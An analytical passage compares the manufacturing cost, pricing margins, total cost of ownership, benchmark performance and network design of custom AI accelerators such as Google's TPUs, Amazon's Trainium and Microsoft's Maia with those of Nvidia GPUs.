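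HBM is also a large part of an accelerator's cost. If the $6,000 of parts in the example includes six stacks at an assumed $500 each, memory makes up half of it. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly raised their 2026 prices for HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, by nearly 20%. A 20% increase would add $600 to each chip, or $1.8 billion over 3 million chips, which is more than raising the packaging yield from 90% to 98% would save.

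Buyers protect themselves with long contracts. Micron said in December 2025 that it had already agreed prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026. Buyers may have to commit large sums, and Nvidia's memory commitments total $160 billion. A small buyer can't match that, and even Google, which reportedly buys its own HBM, has to negotiate with the same three suppliers.

A buyer has more bargaining power if its package works with memory from all three makers. SK hynix was still testing its HBM with EMIB in June. By December, Intel said it had validated memory from three makers for its nine-reticle package. Intel was testing a type of package, and GeekRadar points out that each finished accelerator will still need its own checks before it can switch memory makers.

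Some designers are asking for custom memory. An HBM stack has a base die under its memory layers, and the accelerator needs matching circuits to communicate with it. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that these circuits take up about 16% of a Rubin GPU's die. Marvell has designed a custom base die that takes over much of this work and, it claims, shrinks the circuits on the accelerator by about 60%. On a die like Rubin's, that would free nearly 10% of the area for arithmetic, a valuable gain when wafers are scarce. Nvidia plans custom HBM for Feynman, the generation it expects in 2028. Standard HBM from any maker fits any accelerator built to the standard, but a custom connection gives the buyer less choice of memory supplier.

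### A TPU without CoWoS

Google may also be trying to avoid both shortages with a different kind of chip. In July, Morgan Stanley described Frozen v2, a TPU designed to run Google's Gemini models that would rely on on-die memory and so would not need CoWoS (Zafar (2026), in *Google's 'Frozen V2' TPU hardwires SRAM onto silicon*). The bank expected limited production in 2027 and larger volumes in 2028, and named Marvell as a possible partner. Google has not confirmed the chip.

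TPUs already have on-die memory, called SRAM, which is much faster than HBM. Doing without HBM altogether would be unusual, because SRAM takes up so much space. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 50 GB. At 384 MB of SRAM per chip, it would fill about 130 TPU 8i chips before they stored any conversations. Frozen v2 would presumably give much more of its area to memory, but Google would still need many chips for each copy of a large model, and all of that memory would have to be made on logic wafers. If Google makes the SRAM on an advanced node, it will avoid the queues for packaging and HBM but need more of the wafers that TSMC is already short of.

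## Whether custom chips cost less than Nvidia GPUs

Custom accelerators and Nvidia GPUs come from mostly the same suppliers, so the argument that custom chips cost less depends on margins. Nvidia charges several times what a GPU costs to make, while a design partner such as Broadcom takes a smaller margin. If both kinds of chip cost about the same to make, the custom one should be cheaper to buy, and a company that needs enough of them should save more than it spent on the design. Public figures exist for each step of this argument, though most are estimates.

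### What the chips cost to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of the B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 192 GB of HBM | $2,900 |
| CoWoS-L packaging | $1,100 |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |

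Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. If a wafer holds 60 dies, each good one costs about $470, so the two in a B200 cost about $940. At $15 per gigabyte, its 192 GB of memory costs $2,880. Packaging is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated how much of TSMC's packaging revenue came from Nvidia and divided that by the number of Blackwell GPUs. The cost of failed packages is the least certain, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The investment firm Raymond James separately put the B200's cost at more than $6,000, according to TechRadar.

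Epoch AI estimates that Google's Ironwood costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, less than its estimate for Nvidia's B200. Both chips have 192 GB of HBM, and packaging explains much of the difference in cost. Epoch AI assumes that TPUs use the older CoWoS-S, at $12,000 per packaging wafer and a yield of 95–99%. It puts CoWoS-L, which the B200 uses, at $17,000 per wafer, with a lower yield. At a yield of 98%, which TSMC says it now exceeds, failed packages would add about $80 to the cost of a B200, and the GPU would cost about $5,500, the top of Ironwood's range.

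The two chips therefore cost roughly the same to make. Google may pay several hundred dollars less per chip, which matters little when Nvidia's prices are in the tens of thousands.

Design choices also have a limited effect on manufacturing cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025 across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, while logic dies stayed near 13–14%. A layout that made the logic dies 10% cheaper would cut total component spending by less than 1.5%.

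### From cost to price

Gross margin is a share of the selling price, so

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{cost}}{1-\text{gross margin}}.$$

A chip that costs 100 to make sells for 400 at a 75% margin and for 222 at a 55% margin. When margins are this high, a small change in margin has a large effect on price, and going from 75% to 80% raises the price from 400 to 500.

Nvidia disclosed a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. It expects 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The margin on the GPU alone is probably higher. At the reported price of $30,000 to $40,000, a B200 that costs $6,400 to make has a gross margin of 79–84%. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in servers and racks, whose other parts probably have lower margins.

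Little of this margin pays for engineering. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and development, took about $8 of every $100 in sales that quarter, leaving $67 as operating profit. A company that switches to its own chip mostly avoids paying Nvidia's profit, but it must hire its own engineers.

Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs. Epoch AI estimates it at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50–65%, and reports that the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that the margin on custom accelerators was 45–50%.

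Broadcom's accounts offer a rough check on Epoch's range. In the quarter that ended on August 2, Broadcom (2026) had $7.4 billion more revenue than in the previous quarter and $5.1 billion more gross profit, excluding items such as share-based pay. AI chips brought in about $5.9 billion of the extra revenue. Even if the other $1.5 billion had cost nothing to supply, the added AI sales must have had a gross margin of at least about 60%, assuming that margins on existing sales held steady. This fits Epoch's range but doesn't narrow it much, because AI sales include networking chips, which probably have higher margins than accelerators. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Broadcom's earnings call with a summary, lists growing accelerator sales and rising memory costs as the reasons Broadcom's gross margin will stay under pressure.

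If two chips cost the same to make, the buyer of the custom one saves

$$1-\frac{1-m_{\text{Nvidia}}}{1-m_{\text{partner}}},$$

where $m$ is each seller's gross margin.

| Partner's margin | Nvidia at 71.5% | Nvidia at 74.8% | Nvidia at 80% (GPU alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 29% | 37% | 50% |
| 65% | 19% | 28% | 43% |

The custom chip is cheaper in every case, by 19% to 60%. Estimated prices for actual chips give a larger saving. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood, 60–70% less than the reported price of a B200. Other estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

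### When the partner doesn't mark up everything

The table assumes that the partner earns its margin on the whole chip. If the buyer gets some of the parts at cost, the price falls sharply. Suppose 60 of the 100 passes through at cost and the partner earns 55% on the other 40. The price is then

$$60+\frac{40}{1-0.55}\approx 149,$$

compared with 222 before. At a 60% margin, it falls from 250 to 160.

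This split is realistic for a buyer that supplies its own memory, as Google has reportedly done since TPU 8t. At $15 per gigabyte, memory makes up 52–63% of Ironwood's estimated cost.

Google probably saves much less than the formula suggests, because Counterpoint Research puts Broadcom's mark-up on memory at only 15–20%. If Broadcom also averages a 60% margin on the whole chip, its margin on everything else must be about 78%, which is higher than Nvidia's overall margin. Buying the memory directly would then lower Google's price only from 250 to about 240. If Broadcom instead earned a 60% margin on the other parts, its average margin would be about 41%, below the range that Tan rejected. So either Google gains little by buying its own memory, or one of these estimates is wrong.

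Amazon appears to pay its partners far less. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's H100 GPU sold for more than $20,000. The Trainium2 has a similar amount of memory and about two-thirds of the H100's peak throughput. Raymond James put the H100's manufacturing cost at $3,320. If a Trainium2 costs about the same to make, Amazon's partners keep at most 17% of the price. Epoch AI also cites reporting that Trainium is much less lucrative for Marvell and Alchip than the TPU is for Broadcom. These figures are rough, but they suggest that a company can save a lot by doing more of the back-end design and foundry management itself, as Amazon seems to.

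### How many chips pay for a design

The savings have to cover the fixed cost of the design. The break-even volume is

$$N=\frac{\text{fixed cost}}{\text{saving per chip}}.$$

Assuming a fixed cost of $500 million and a saving of $5,000 per chip, a company needs 100,000 chips to break even. The $5,000 saving is a cautious assumption for Google. Even at $14,700, the top of Epoch's range, an Ironwood would cost $15,300 less than a $30,000 B200, and Google would break even at about 33,000 chips.

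The largest buyers pass these volumes quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 100,000 in less than two weeks, and that Amazon received about 335,000 Trainium2 chips in the last quarter of 2025, or 100,000 in about four weeks.

However, a chip program costs more than a single design. Google now makes several designs at once and pays compiler engineers every year. If the program cost $2 billion a year, an assumed figure, Google would have to save $5,000 on each of 400,000 chips a year to break even. That is about half the number of chips Broadcom ships in a quarter. A company that needed only 50,000 accelerators would save $250 million at the same rate, which wouldn't cover a $500 million design, so it would do better to buy GPUs.

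A company also has to spend the design money years before it saves anything. If it could earn 10% a year on that money elsewhere and spends the $500 million two years before the chips are ready, the break-even volume rises to 121,000 chips.

Some designs never save anything. If the chance of success is $q$, the average saving covers the cost only when

$$N=\frac{\text{fixed cost}}{q\times\text{saving per chip}}.$$

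If the chip has a 50% chance of success, the figure doubles from 100,000 chips to 200,000. Even this understates the risk, because a company whose chip fails also has to buy GPUs at short notice from a supplier that can't meet demand.

Tesla abandoned its D1 chip even though it worked. According to Tom's Hardware, the 7-nanometer D1 had 354 cores and a peak throughput of 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 40% of Trillium's. Elon Musk said he shut down Dojo, the project behind the chip, once it was clear that "all paths converged to AI6", a chip Tesla is developing to run its models. By his account, the company could no longer justify a second design. Tesla now trains on Nvidia hardware.

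Microsoft's Maia 100 reportedly never ran AI services at scale, but it and Dojo are too few cases to estimate how often custom chips fail. Most published estimates of savings describe Google's TPU, the oldest of these programs. A company designing its first chip, such as OpenAI, will probably have a lower chance of success and save less than Google.

### Total cost of ownership

A buyer also pays for servers, networking, power, buildings and repairs. The total cost of ownership (TCO) is the price of the chip plus these costs over the chip's working life.

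In the best-known comparison, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that Google's total cost of ownership per chip was about 44% lower for Ironwood than for Nvidia's GB200, which combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors. Tom's Hardware later attributed the 44% figure to Google, but it is an outside estimate.

Part of the saving comes from the rest of the system, because Nvidia also earns a margin on the processors, switches, network cards and cables it sells with its GPUs. Google pays Broadcom a high margin on the TPU, but SemiAnalysis says this is much less overall than Google would pay Nvidia.

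The prices of finished racks give a similar result. Broadcom's reported sale to Anthropic works out to about $25,000 per Ironwood chip. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 72-GPU GB200 rack costs $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU. At those prices, the TPU rack would be 43–49% cheaper per chip. Using HSBC's lower estimate of $2.6 million for the GB200 rack, the saving would be 31%. This is only a rough check because the racks may contain different amounts of networking equipment.

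The percentage saved on TCO is smaller than the percentage saved on the chip because some costs don't depend on who designed the chip. If power and buildings cost $10,000 per chip for either system, a $25,000 TPU costs $35,000 in total and a $46,500 GPU costs $56,500. The TPU still saves $21,500, but that is 38% of the GPU's total cost, compared with 46% of its purchase price.

### Why outside customers save less

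Patel and colleagues estimate that outside customers pay up to 30% less for Ironwood than for a GB200. These customers save less than Google does because Google adds a margin when it rents out TPUs. At the full 30% discount, for every $100 a GB200 costs, Ironwood costs the customer $70 and Google $56, so Google keeps $14, or 20% of what the customer pays.

The 30% figure is an upper limit because it is based on the price SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic pays, about $1.60 per TPU per hour, which is at the low end of the prices it has heard for outside customers. Anthropic orders in huge volumes and helps Google improve the hardware and software, so Google had good reason to offer it a low price. At $1.60 an hour, 600,000 TPUs would bring in $8.4 billion a year, which is consistent with SemiAnalysis's $42 billion valuation of the whole rental deal if the contract lasts five years.

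SemiAnalysis also estimates that outside customers pay up to 41% less for Ironwood than for the newer GB300. The saving is larger because the GB300 costs more, but the GB300 also has 288 GB of memory per GPU, compared with 192 GB per Ironwood chip, so a customer whose models need the extra memory would save less.

None of these percentages measures the cost of a given amount of work. Ironwood has about 10% less peak throughput than a GB200, so Google saves about 38% per unit of peak throughput and an outside customer saves about 22%. The savings on real models could be larger or smaller, depending on how much of its peak each chip delivers. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google would break even if Ironwood reached 15% of its peak while a GB300 reached 30%. Anthropic, which also pays Google's margin, would need Ironwood to reach 19%.

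### Newer chips

These estimates came out before Nvidia's Rubin and Google's eighth-generation TPUs were in use. SemiAnalysis compared those chips too, but only for paying subscribers.

IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports a more recent public forecast, made in August 2026 by Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak. He expected Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, at a gross margin of 30%. The customer would then pay about $26 billion per gigawatt, and each gigawatt would cost Google about $18 billion. If Nvidia receives $30 billion for a gigawatt of Rubin systems, the figure assumed earlier to work out the value of a wafer, Google saves about 39% and its customer about 12%.

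The $30 billion is a guess, and a gigawatt of one system may do more work than a gigawatt of the other. Still, the forecast suggests that Google's own saving has held up better than its customers'. The margins point the same way. If Broadcom keeps 60% of what Google pays for a chip and Google keeps 30% of what the customer pays, the combined margin is

$$1-(0.4\times0.7)=72\%.$$

This is the top of Nvidia's forecast range for its next quarter. An outside customer would then save almost nothing on the chip itself, so any savings would have to come from the rest of the system or from a TPU that costs less to make. Any discount from Nvidia would reduce the savings further.

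### List prices and companies' own claims

Some comparisons depend mostly on which price the analyst uses. Google's own benchmarks gave Trillium about four times the performance per dollar of an H100 on language models, according to Tom's Hardware. In late 2025, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Trillium one-fifth the performance per dollar of Nvidia GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that this benchmark used new, poorly optimized software and Google's list price of $2.70 per chip per hour, which they say no major customer comes close to paying. Their objection is reasonable for Anthropic, but a small company that pays list price and uses off-the-shelf software may well find GPUs cheaper.

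Microsoft claims that Maia 200 gives 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had, so the same work would cost about 23% less ($1/1.3\approx0.77$). The saving is plausible and much smaller than SemiAnalysis's estimate for Google, but Microsoft chose both the test and the comparison. Tom's Hardware mentions an advantage of "up to 65%" in total cost of ownership for custom chips that run models, but gives no source.

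### Google's payback claim

In September 2026, Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said that the company's AI servers as a whole earn back their cost in less than two years, and its own chips in half that time (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*).

The payback time depends on what the servers earn as well as on what they cost:

$$\text{payback time}=\frac{\text{purchase cost}}{\text{yearly revenue}-\text{yearly running cost}}.$$

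A $24,000 server that earns $12,000 a year, after subtracting running costs, pays for itself in two years. If a shortage of AI chips doubles that income, the server pays for itself in one year, even though it still costs $24,000.

The rent Anthropic is estimated to pay Google seems too low for an Ironwood to pay for itself in under a year. At $1.60 an hour, a chip that is never idle brings in about $14,000 a year. That would have to cover the chip, its installation, its share of the server and network, and its power, and the chip alone costs an estimated $12,000. Google must therefore be earning more from other customers or its own products, paying much less than analysts think, or averaging in older, cheaper chips. A Trillium rented at the $2.70 list price would bring in about $23,700 a year, enough to cover the chip's estimated price of $4,100 in about nine weeks.

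Kurian's comparison of the two payback times is more useful than the times themselves, because a general rise in rental prices would shorten both. If TPUs and GPUs earned the same net income per chip, a chip with half the payback time would cost half as much, which is not far from SemiAnalysis's 44%.

But "AI servers as a whole" presumably includes the TPUs. Suppose TPUs account for 30% of Google's spending on AI servers and pay back in one year, while all the servers together take two. The payback time for the rest, $p$, then satisfies

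$$\frac{0.3}{1}+\frac{0.7}{p}=\frac{1}{2},$$

which gives 3.5 years. For cost alone to explain that gap, GPU servers would have to cost 3.5 times as much as TPU servers that earn the same income. The rack prices and TCO estimates suggest a ratio of two at most. So unless Kurian left the TPUs out of the overall figure, Google's own chips probably also earn more for each dollar spent because of what Google uses them for or charges for them.

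## Whether custom chips perform as well as Nvidia GPUs

A cheaper chip saves money only if it does enough work, and no single number measures that. A chip can have more arithmetic units than its rival but less memory bandwidth, or good hardware but poor software. Different people work on each of these, so a gap in one measure usually shows whose work caused it.

| Measure | What it means | Where a shortfall usually comes from |
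|---|---|---|
| Peak throughput | The most arithmetic the chip could do per second | Too few multipliers (front-end design), a slow clock (back-end design) or an older process node |
| Sustained throughput | The arithmetic it can keep up for hours | Power delivery and cooling (layout and packaging), or inefficient code |
| Memory bandwidth | How fast data arrives from HBM | Fewer or slower memory stacks (packaging and purchasing) |
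| Network speed | How fast chips exchange data | Slow SerDes, or wiring that sends data through many chips |
| Software | How much of the hardware real programs can use | Compilers and kernels |

Patel and Singh use the roofline model to work out whether arithmetic or memory is the limit. If a chip has peak throughput $P$ and memory bandwidth $B$, and a program does $I$ operations for every byte it fetches, then

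$$\text{throughput} \le \min(P,\; B \times I).$$

When a model processes a long prompt, the chip uses each weight for thousands of tokens at once, so $I$ is high and arithmetic speed limits performance. When the model generates an answer, the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token. Suppose the chip is serving one user and each token requires 30 GB of weights. Google's Ironwood, with 7.37 TB/s of bandwidth, could generate at most 246 tokens a second, and a GPU in Nvidia's GB200, with about 8 TB/s, could generate at most 267. Doubling the number of multipliers on either chip would not raise these limits, because memory bandwidth sets them.

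### Specifications at the same precision

Halving the bits in each number typically doubles a chip's peak throughput, so comparing one chip's 4-bit figure (FP4) with another's 8-bit figure (FP8) is misleading. This table gives FP8 peaks in petaflops, or quadrillions of operations per second.

| Chip | In service | Peak FP8 (petaflops) | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | Around the end of 2024 | 5.0 | 192 | about 8 |
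| Google Ironwood | November 2025 | 4.6 | 192 | 7.4 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 | 144 | 4.9 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | January 2026 | 5.0 | 216 | 7.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 (inferred) | 288 | 22 |
| Google TPU 8t | Late 2026 | 6.3 (inferred) | 216 | 6.5 |
| Google TPU 8i | Late 2026 | 5.0 or 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 |
| Meta MTIA 400 | By 2027 (planned) | 6.0 | 288 | 9.2 |
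| Meta MTIA 500 | 2027 (planned) | 10.0 | up to 512 | 27.6 |

The table's FP8 figure for Rubin is an estimate, half of the 35 petaflops that Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* gives for FP4 training. The 8t figure is estimated the same way, since Gupta and Mugazambi say FP4 doubles the throughput of the chip's matrix units. They give the 8i 10.1 petaflops in FP4, but heise online reports 11.6 exaflops in FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, which also works out to 10.1 petaflops per chip, so one of the two precision labels must be wrong or incomplete. Tom's Hardware prints the MTIA chips' memory bandwidth in terabits, but the table lists the figures as terabytes because, in terabits, the MTIA 400 would have less bandwidth than Google's Trillium, which has a ninth as much memory.

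Before Rubin, the best custom chips had nearly caught up with Nvidia's GPUs in peak performance. Patel and colleagues note that Google's Trillium came close to the H100's peak two years after the H100, and Ironwood came close to Blackwell's about one year after Blackwell. Rubin then opened a wide gap, with a peak 2.8 times that of Google's 8t and 3.8 times that of Ironwood.

The process node explains little of this, because Rubin, Ironwood, Trainium3 and Maia 200 all use TSMC's 3-nanometer generation. Most of the gap in arithmetic must come from how much silicon and power Nvidia's designers gave to low-precision multipliers. The gap in bandwidth comes from memory, since Rubin uses HBM4 while Google kept the older HBM3E for the 8t. Google also ran that memory more slowly than in Ironwood, so the 8t has 11.5% less bandwidth than Ironwood despite having 12.5% more memory. According to an analysis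 cited by Tom's Hardware, Google did this to raise yield and reduce cost.

Comparing single chips also favors the company with the biggest chips. Three 8t chips have slightly more FP8 throughput than one Rubin, 89% of its bandwidth and more than twice its memory. A buyer would accept three chips in place of one if they cost less in total, used no more power and could exchange data fast enough.

Amazon plans to catch up with Nvidia in the second half of 2027 with Trainium4. It expects the chip to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance, five times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). That would mean 24.5 TB/s of bandwidth and 288 GB of memory, close to Rubin's figures but about a year after Rubin. The tenfold increase is probably for FP4. Amazon originally targeted six times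 the FP4 performance and three times the FP8, which makes sense if Trainium3 runs FP4 no faster than FP8. Ten times would then be about 25 petaflops in FP4, compared with Rubin's 35.

Amazon raised its targets during the past year and used AI agents for some of the engineering. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) reports that the agents ran hundreds of power experiments in parallel and made a key training circuit 30% more energy-efficient. They took less than a week to do work that used to take months.

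### How much of the peak a chip delivers

Ironwood's peak is about 8% below the GB200's, but neither chip reaches its peak in practice. A GPU adjusts its clock rate to stay within its power and temperature limits. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia and AMD calculate their advertised peaks from the highest clock rate the chip can reach, even if it can hold that rate only briefly. Some tests also multiply matrices full of zeros, which takes less power because few transistors switch.

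Even in matrix-multiplication tests designed to run as fast as possible, Nvidia's Hopper GPUs reached about 80% of their peak, Blackwell reached 70-something percent, and AMD's MI300 series reached between 50% and 70%. Training a real model gives much lower figures, because chips also wait for memory and for each other. Engineers measure this with model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of the peak that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

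$$\text{MFU}=\frac{6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips}\times\text{peak throughput}}.$$

Patel and colleagues give 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs.

Some press coverage has confused utilization in matrix-multiplication tests with utilization in training. Tom's Hardware wrote that SemiAnalysis put model FLOP utilization, the training measure, at roughly 90% for TPUs and 70–80% for GPUs. The GPU range matches the matrix-multiplication tests. Patel and colleagues suggest that a skilled team could reach 40% in training on Ironwood, and the public part of their article has no 90% figure. Anyone who mistakes 70–80% for a GPU's utilization in training will expect it to train models more than twice as fast as it does.

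At 30% utilization, 1,000 GB200 GPUs training a 100-billion-parameter model in FP8 would process 2.5 million tokens a second. The same number of Ironwood chips would process 2.3 million at 30% utilization and 3.1 million at 40%, and would match the GPUs at 32.5%. Slightly better software can therefore make up for Ironwood's lower peak speed.

Patel and colleagues expect Google's Ironwood to achieve higher utilization than Nvidia's Blackwell, partly because Google used to build TPUs mainly for itself and had little reason to exaggerate their peak performance. The prediction is reasonable, but they don't report a training run that measured utilization.

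### Fine-tuning the same model on both

Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, measured a training job on both Google TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. They trained Gemma 4 31B to write Verilog, using about 10,000 examples and LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They chose the two systems because Google charged similar prices for them.

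| | TPU run | GPU run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 4 TPU v5p | 2 Nvidia H100 |
| Combined 16-bit peak (petaflops) | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| Time (hours) | 3.34 | 5.39 |
| Price per hour | $16.80 | $22.12 |
| Total cost | $56.11 | $119.23 |
| Test problems solved per attempt | 64.1% | 69.7% |

The TPU run cost less than half as much, but both runs used only a small share of their chips' peak speed. LoRA needs only about four operations per parameter for each token because it doesn't update the original weights. The TPUs processed 763 tokens a second, so they did useful work at about 5% of their peak. The GPUs processed 486, which is about 3% of theirs.

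To avoid compatibility problems, the researchers ran the GPU program without the compiler in PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models. PyTorch then launched each operation separately, which added delays. Both chips had so much unused capacity that a better GPU program could have narrowed or reversed the gap, so the experiment compares two ways of running a job more than the chips themselves.

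The cost also depends on Google's prices. The GPU run used 10.8 GPU-hours at about $11 each. If an H100 rented for less than $5.20 an hour, the GPU run would have cost less than the TPU run.

The difference in accuracy probably has little to do with the hardware. The model trained on TPUs learned only from the answers, which made up about 15% of the tokens, while the model trained on GPUs also learned from the prompts. The researchers also tested the two models with different software, on only 156 problems with five attempts at each. The slight difference in training also makes the cost comparison less exact.

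Moving the training code to TPUs took roughly a week. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, a week costs about $7,700. Each TPU run saved $63, so the team would need about 120 runs to recover the cost of the move. A company that trains on thousands of chips would recover it almost at once.

The same researchers compared eight Trillium TPUs with two H100s for running Gemma. Each system cost about $22 an hour. With 512-token prompts, the H100s produced 6% more output. With 4,096-token prompts, the TPUs produced 66% more and started answering in 61 milliseconds, compared with 1,443 milliseconds for the GPUs. The GPUs' delay was mostly time spent in a queue, because four of these prompts arrived every second and reading them would have taken more than half of the two GPUs' peak throughput. The eight TPUs had 3.7 times that peak throughput for the same price. They also stored conversations in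 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which let them fit twice as many in the same memory.

One result from these tests can't be right as reported. For prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the paper reports a median delay of 62 milliseconds for the TPUs and 99 milliseconds for the GPUs. But passing 15,360 tokens through 31 billion parameters takes at least 130 milliseconds at the TPUs' peak speed and 480 milliseconds at the GPUs'. The software may have reused saved work from earlier prompts. Each test also used only 30 prompts, so the serving results are a rough guide at best.

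### Running large models for many users

SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, now covers TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs, and it tests newer chips on much larger models. In September 2026 Ibarra and colleagues published the benchmark's first results for Ironwood, comparing it with two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, in FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

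| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, when each user gets 20 a second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token in that test (seconds) | 5.41 | 3.75 | 2.40 |
| Cost per million tokens, when each user gets 100 a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 when each user received 20 tokens a second. It was only 5% faster, so its hourly cost, which SemiAnalysis estimates for an outside buyer, must have been about 30% lower ($1.05 \times 1.43 \approx 1.50$). When each user received 100 tokens a second, the same hourly costs imply that Ironwood was about 14% slower than the B200 but still cheaper per token. Users also waited longer for Ironwood's answers to begin, which matters for a chatbot but much less for work that runs overnight.

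The choice of FP8 helped Ironwood. Ironwood can't do FP4 arithmetic natively, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains, while Blackwell can. Ibarra and colleagues say Nvidia still leads for customers who accept the loss of quality with FP4.

They also left out disaggregated serving, a method used by large services in which some chips process prompts while others generate answers. Google uses it internally, but its software for outside customers didn't yet support it well. In a separate comparison, a GB300 system that used the method had about 30% better performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, while Ironwood was competitive at short and long ones. SemiAnalysis based that comparison on Google's own costs, which are lower than what outside customers pay, so those customers would have gotten less performance per dollar from Ironwood.

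Amazon's Trainium3 has done well against newer Nvidia hardware. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, replayed real sessions from AI coding agents on several kinds of chip. At every response speed tested, Trainium3 had better performance per dollar than any accelerator except Rubin. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that the model was a 744-billion-parameter version of GLM-5 running in FP4. Trainium3 led the GB300 system by 4%, and at best it had 2.28 times the performance per dollar. The GB300 again produced its first token sooner.

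On paper, Trainium3 has half of Blackwell's peak FP8 performance and about 60% of its memory bandwidth. Chen and colleagues attribute Trainium3's strengths to Amazon's low supply costs and the chip's design. Trainium3 has special circuits that prepare memory transfers, so it can reach its full memory bandwidth even when it fetches small pieces of data. Nvidia's GPUs can't do this, so a GPU with more bandwidth on its specification sheet can lose part of that advantage in use.

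In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) tested early samples of Nvidia's newer Rubin system in July on the language model DeepSeek R1. Rubin had five times the performance per dollar of the GB200, a Blackwell system, and 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. These results can't be compared directly with Ironwood's, because the model and settings were different. But Ironwood's 50% advantage over Blackwell is unlikely to keep it ahead of Rubin, so Google needs the 8i to compete. Google says the 8i has up to 80% better performance per dollar than Ironwood.

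All of these tests except the one on Gemma come from a single firm, which also sells its cost estimates. Google's and Amazon's engineers helped tune or check the tests of their companies' chips. But the firm publishes its benchmark code and also reports results that favor Nvidia.

### Google's torus and Nvidia's switches

A large model has to run across many chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in a rack with NVLink, its own system of fast links and switches. Data travels between any two GPUs through a switch, without passing through a third GPU.

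Google connects its chips mostly to each other. Each Ironwood chip has direct links to six neighbors, two along each of three axes, and the end of every row connects back to its start, a layout called a 3D torus. According to Patel and colleagues, 64 chips form a cube that fills one rack and is wired inside with copper. Fiber links connect the cube's faces to optical switches, which redirect light without converting it to electrical signals. The switches can join 144 cubes into a network of 9,216 chips. The torus is cheaper than most switched networks because it needs fewer switches and ports.

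The drawback is distance. On a ring of $n$ chips, the farthest chip is $n/2$ steps away, so in a network of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, data may need

$$\frac{8}{2}+\frac{8}{2}+\frac{16}{2}=16$$

hops to arrive. This matters little when chips mainly talk to their neighbors, as they usually do in training. It matters more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks that could be on any chip.

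Google therefore gave the 8i a different network, called Boardfly. It links every chip in a small group directly to the others and then connects the groups, so data needs at most 7 hops to travel between any two of 1,024 chips. Gupta and Mugazambi say this reduces delays by up to 50% in work that involves a lot of communication between chips. They also say the 8t keeps the torus, which ServeTheHome describes as better for training models than for running them.

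The speed of each link depends on SerDes, which Google's design partners supply. Google Cloud says the 8i doubles Ironwood's bandwidth between chips to 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) a second, so Ironwood has about 1.2 terabytes a second, compared with 1.8 for a Blackwell GPU. Some of a TPU's bandwidth also goes to passing along other chips' data. Nvidia's network is therefore faster within a rack, but a job that needs more than 72 Blackwell GPUs has to send data outside NVLink over a slower network. A TPU job can grow to thousands of chips before its data has to leave Google's faster network.

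Few jobs use all 9,216 chips, because a single failure can interrupt the whole job. If each cube works 99.9% of the time, all 144 work at once only 87% of the time. Google offers customers groups of up to 2,048 chips. When a cube fails, the optical switches can replace it with any other working cube in the data center.

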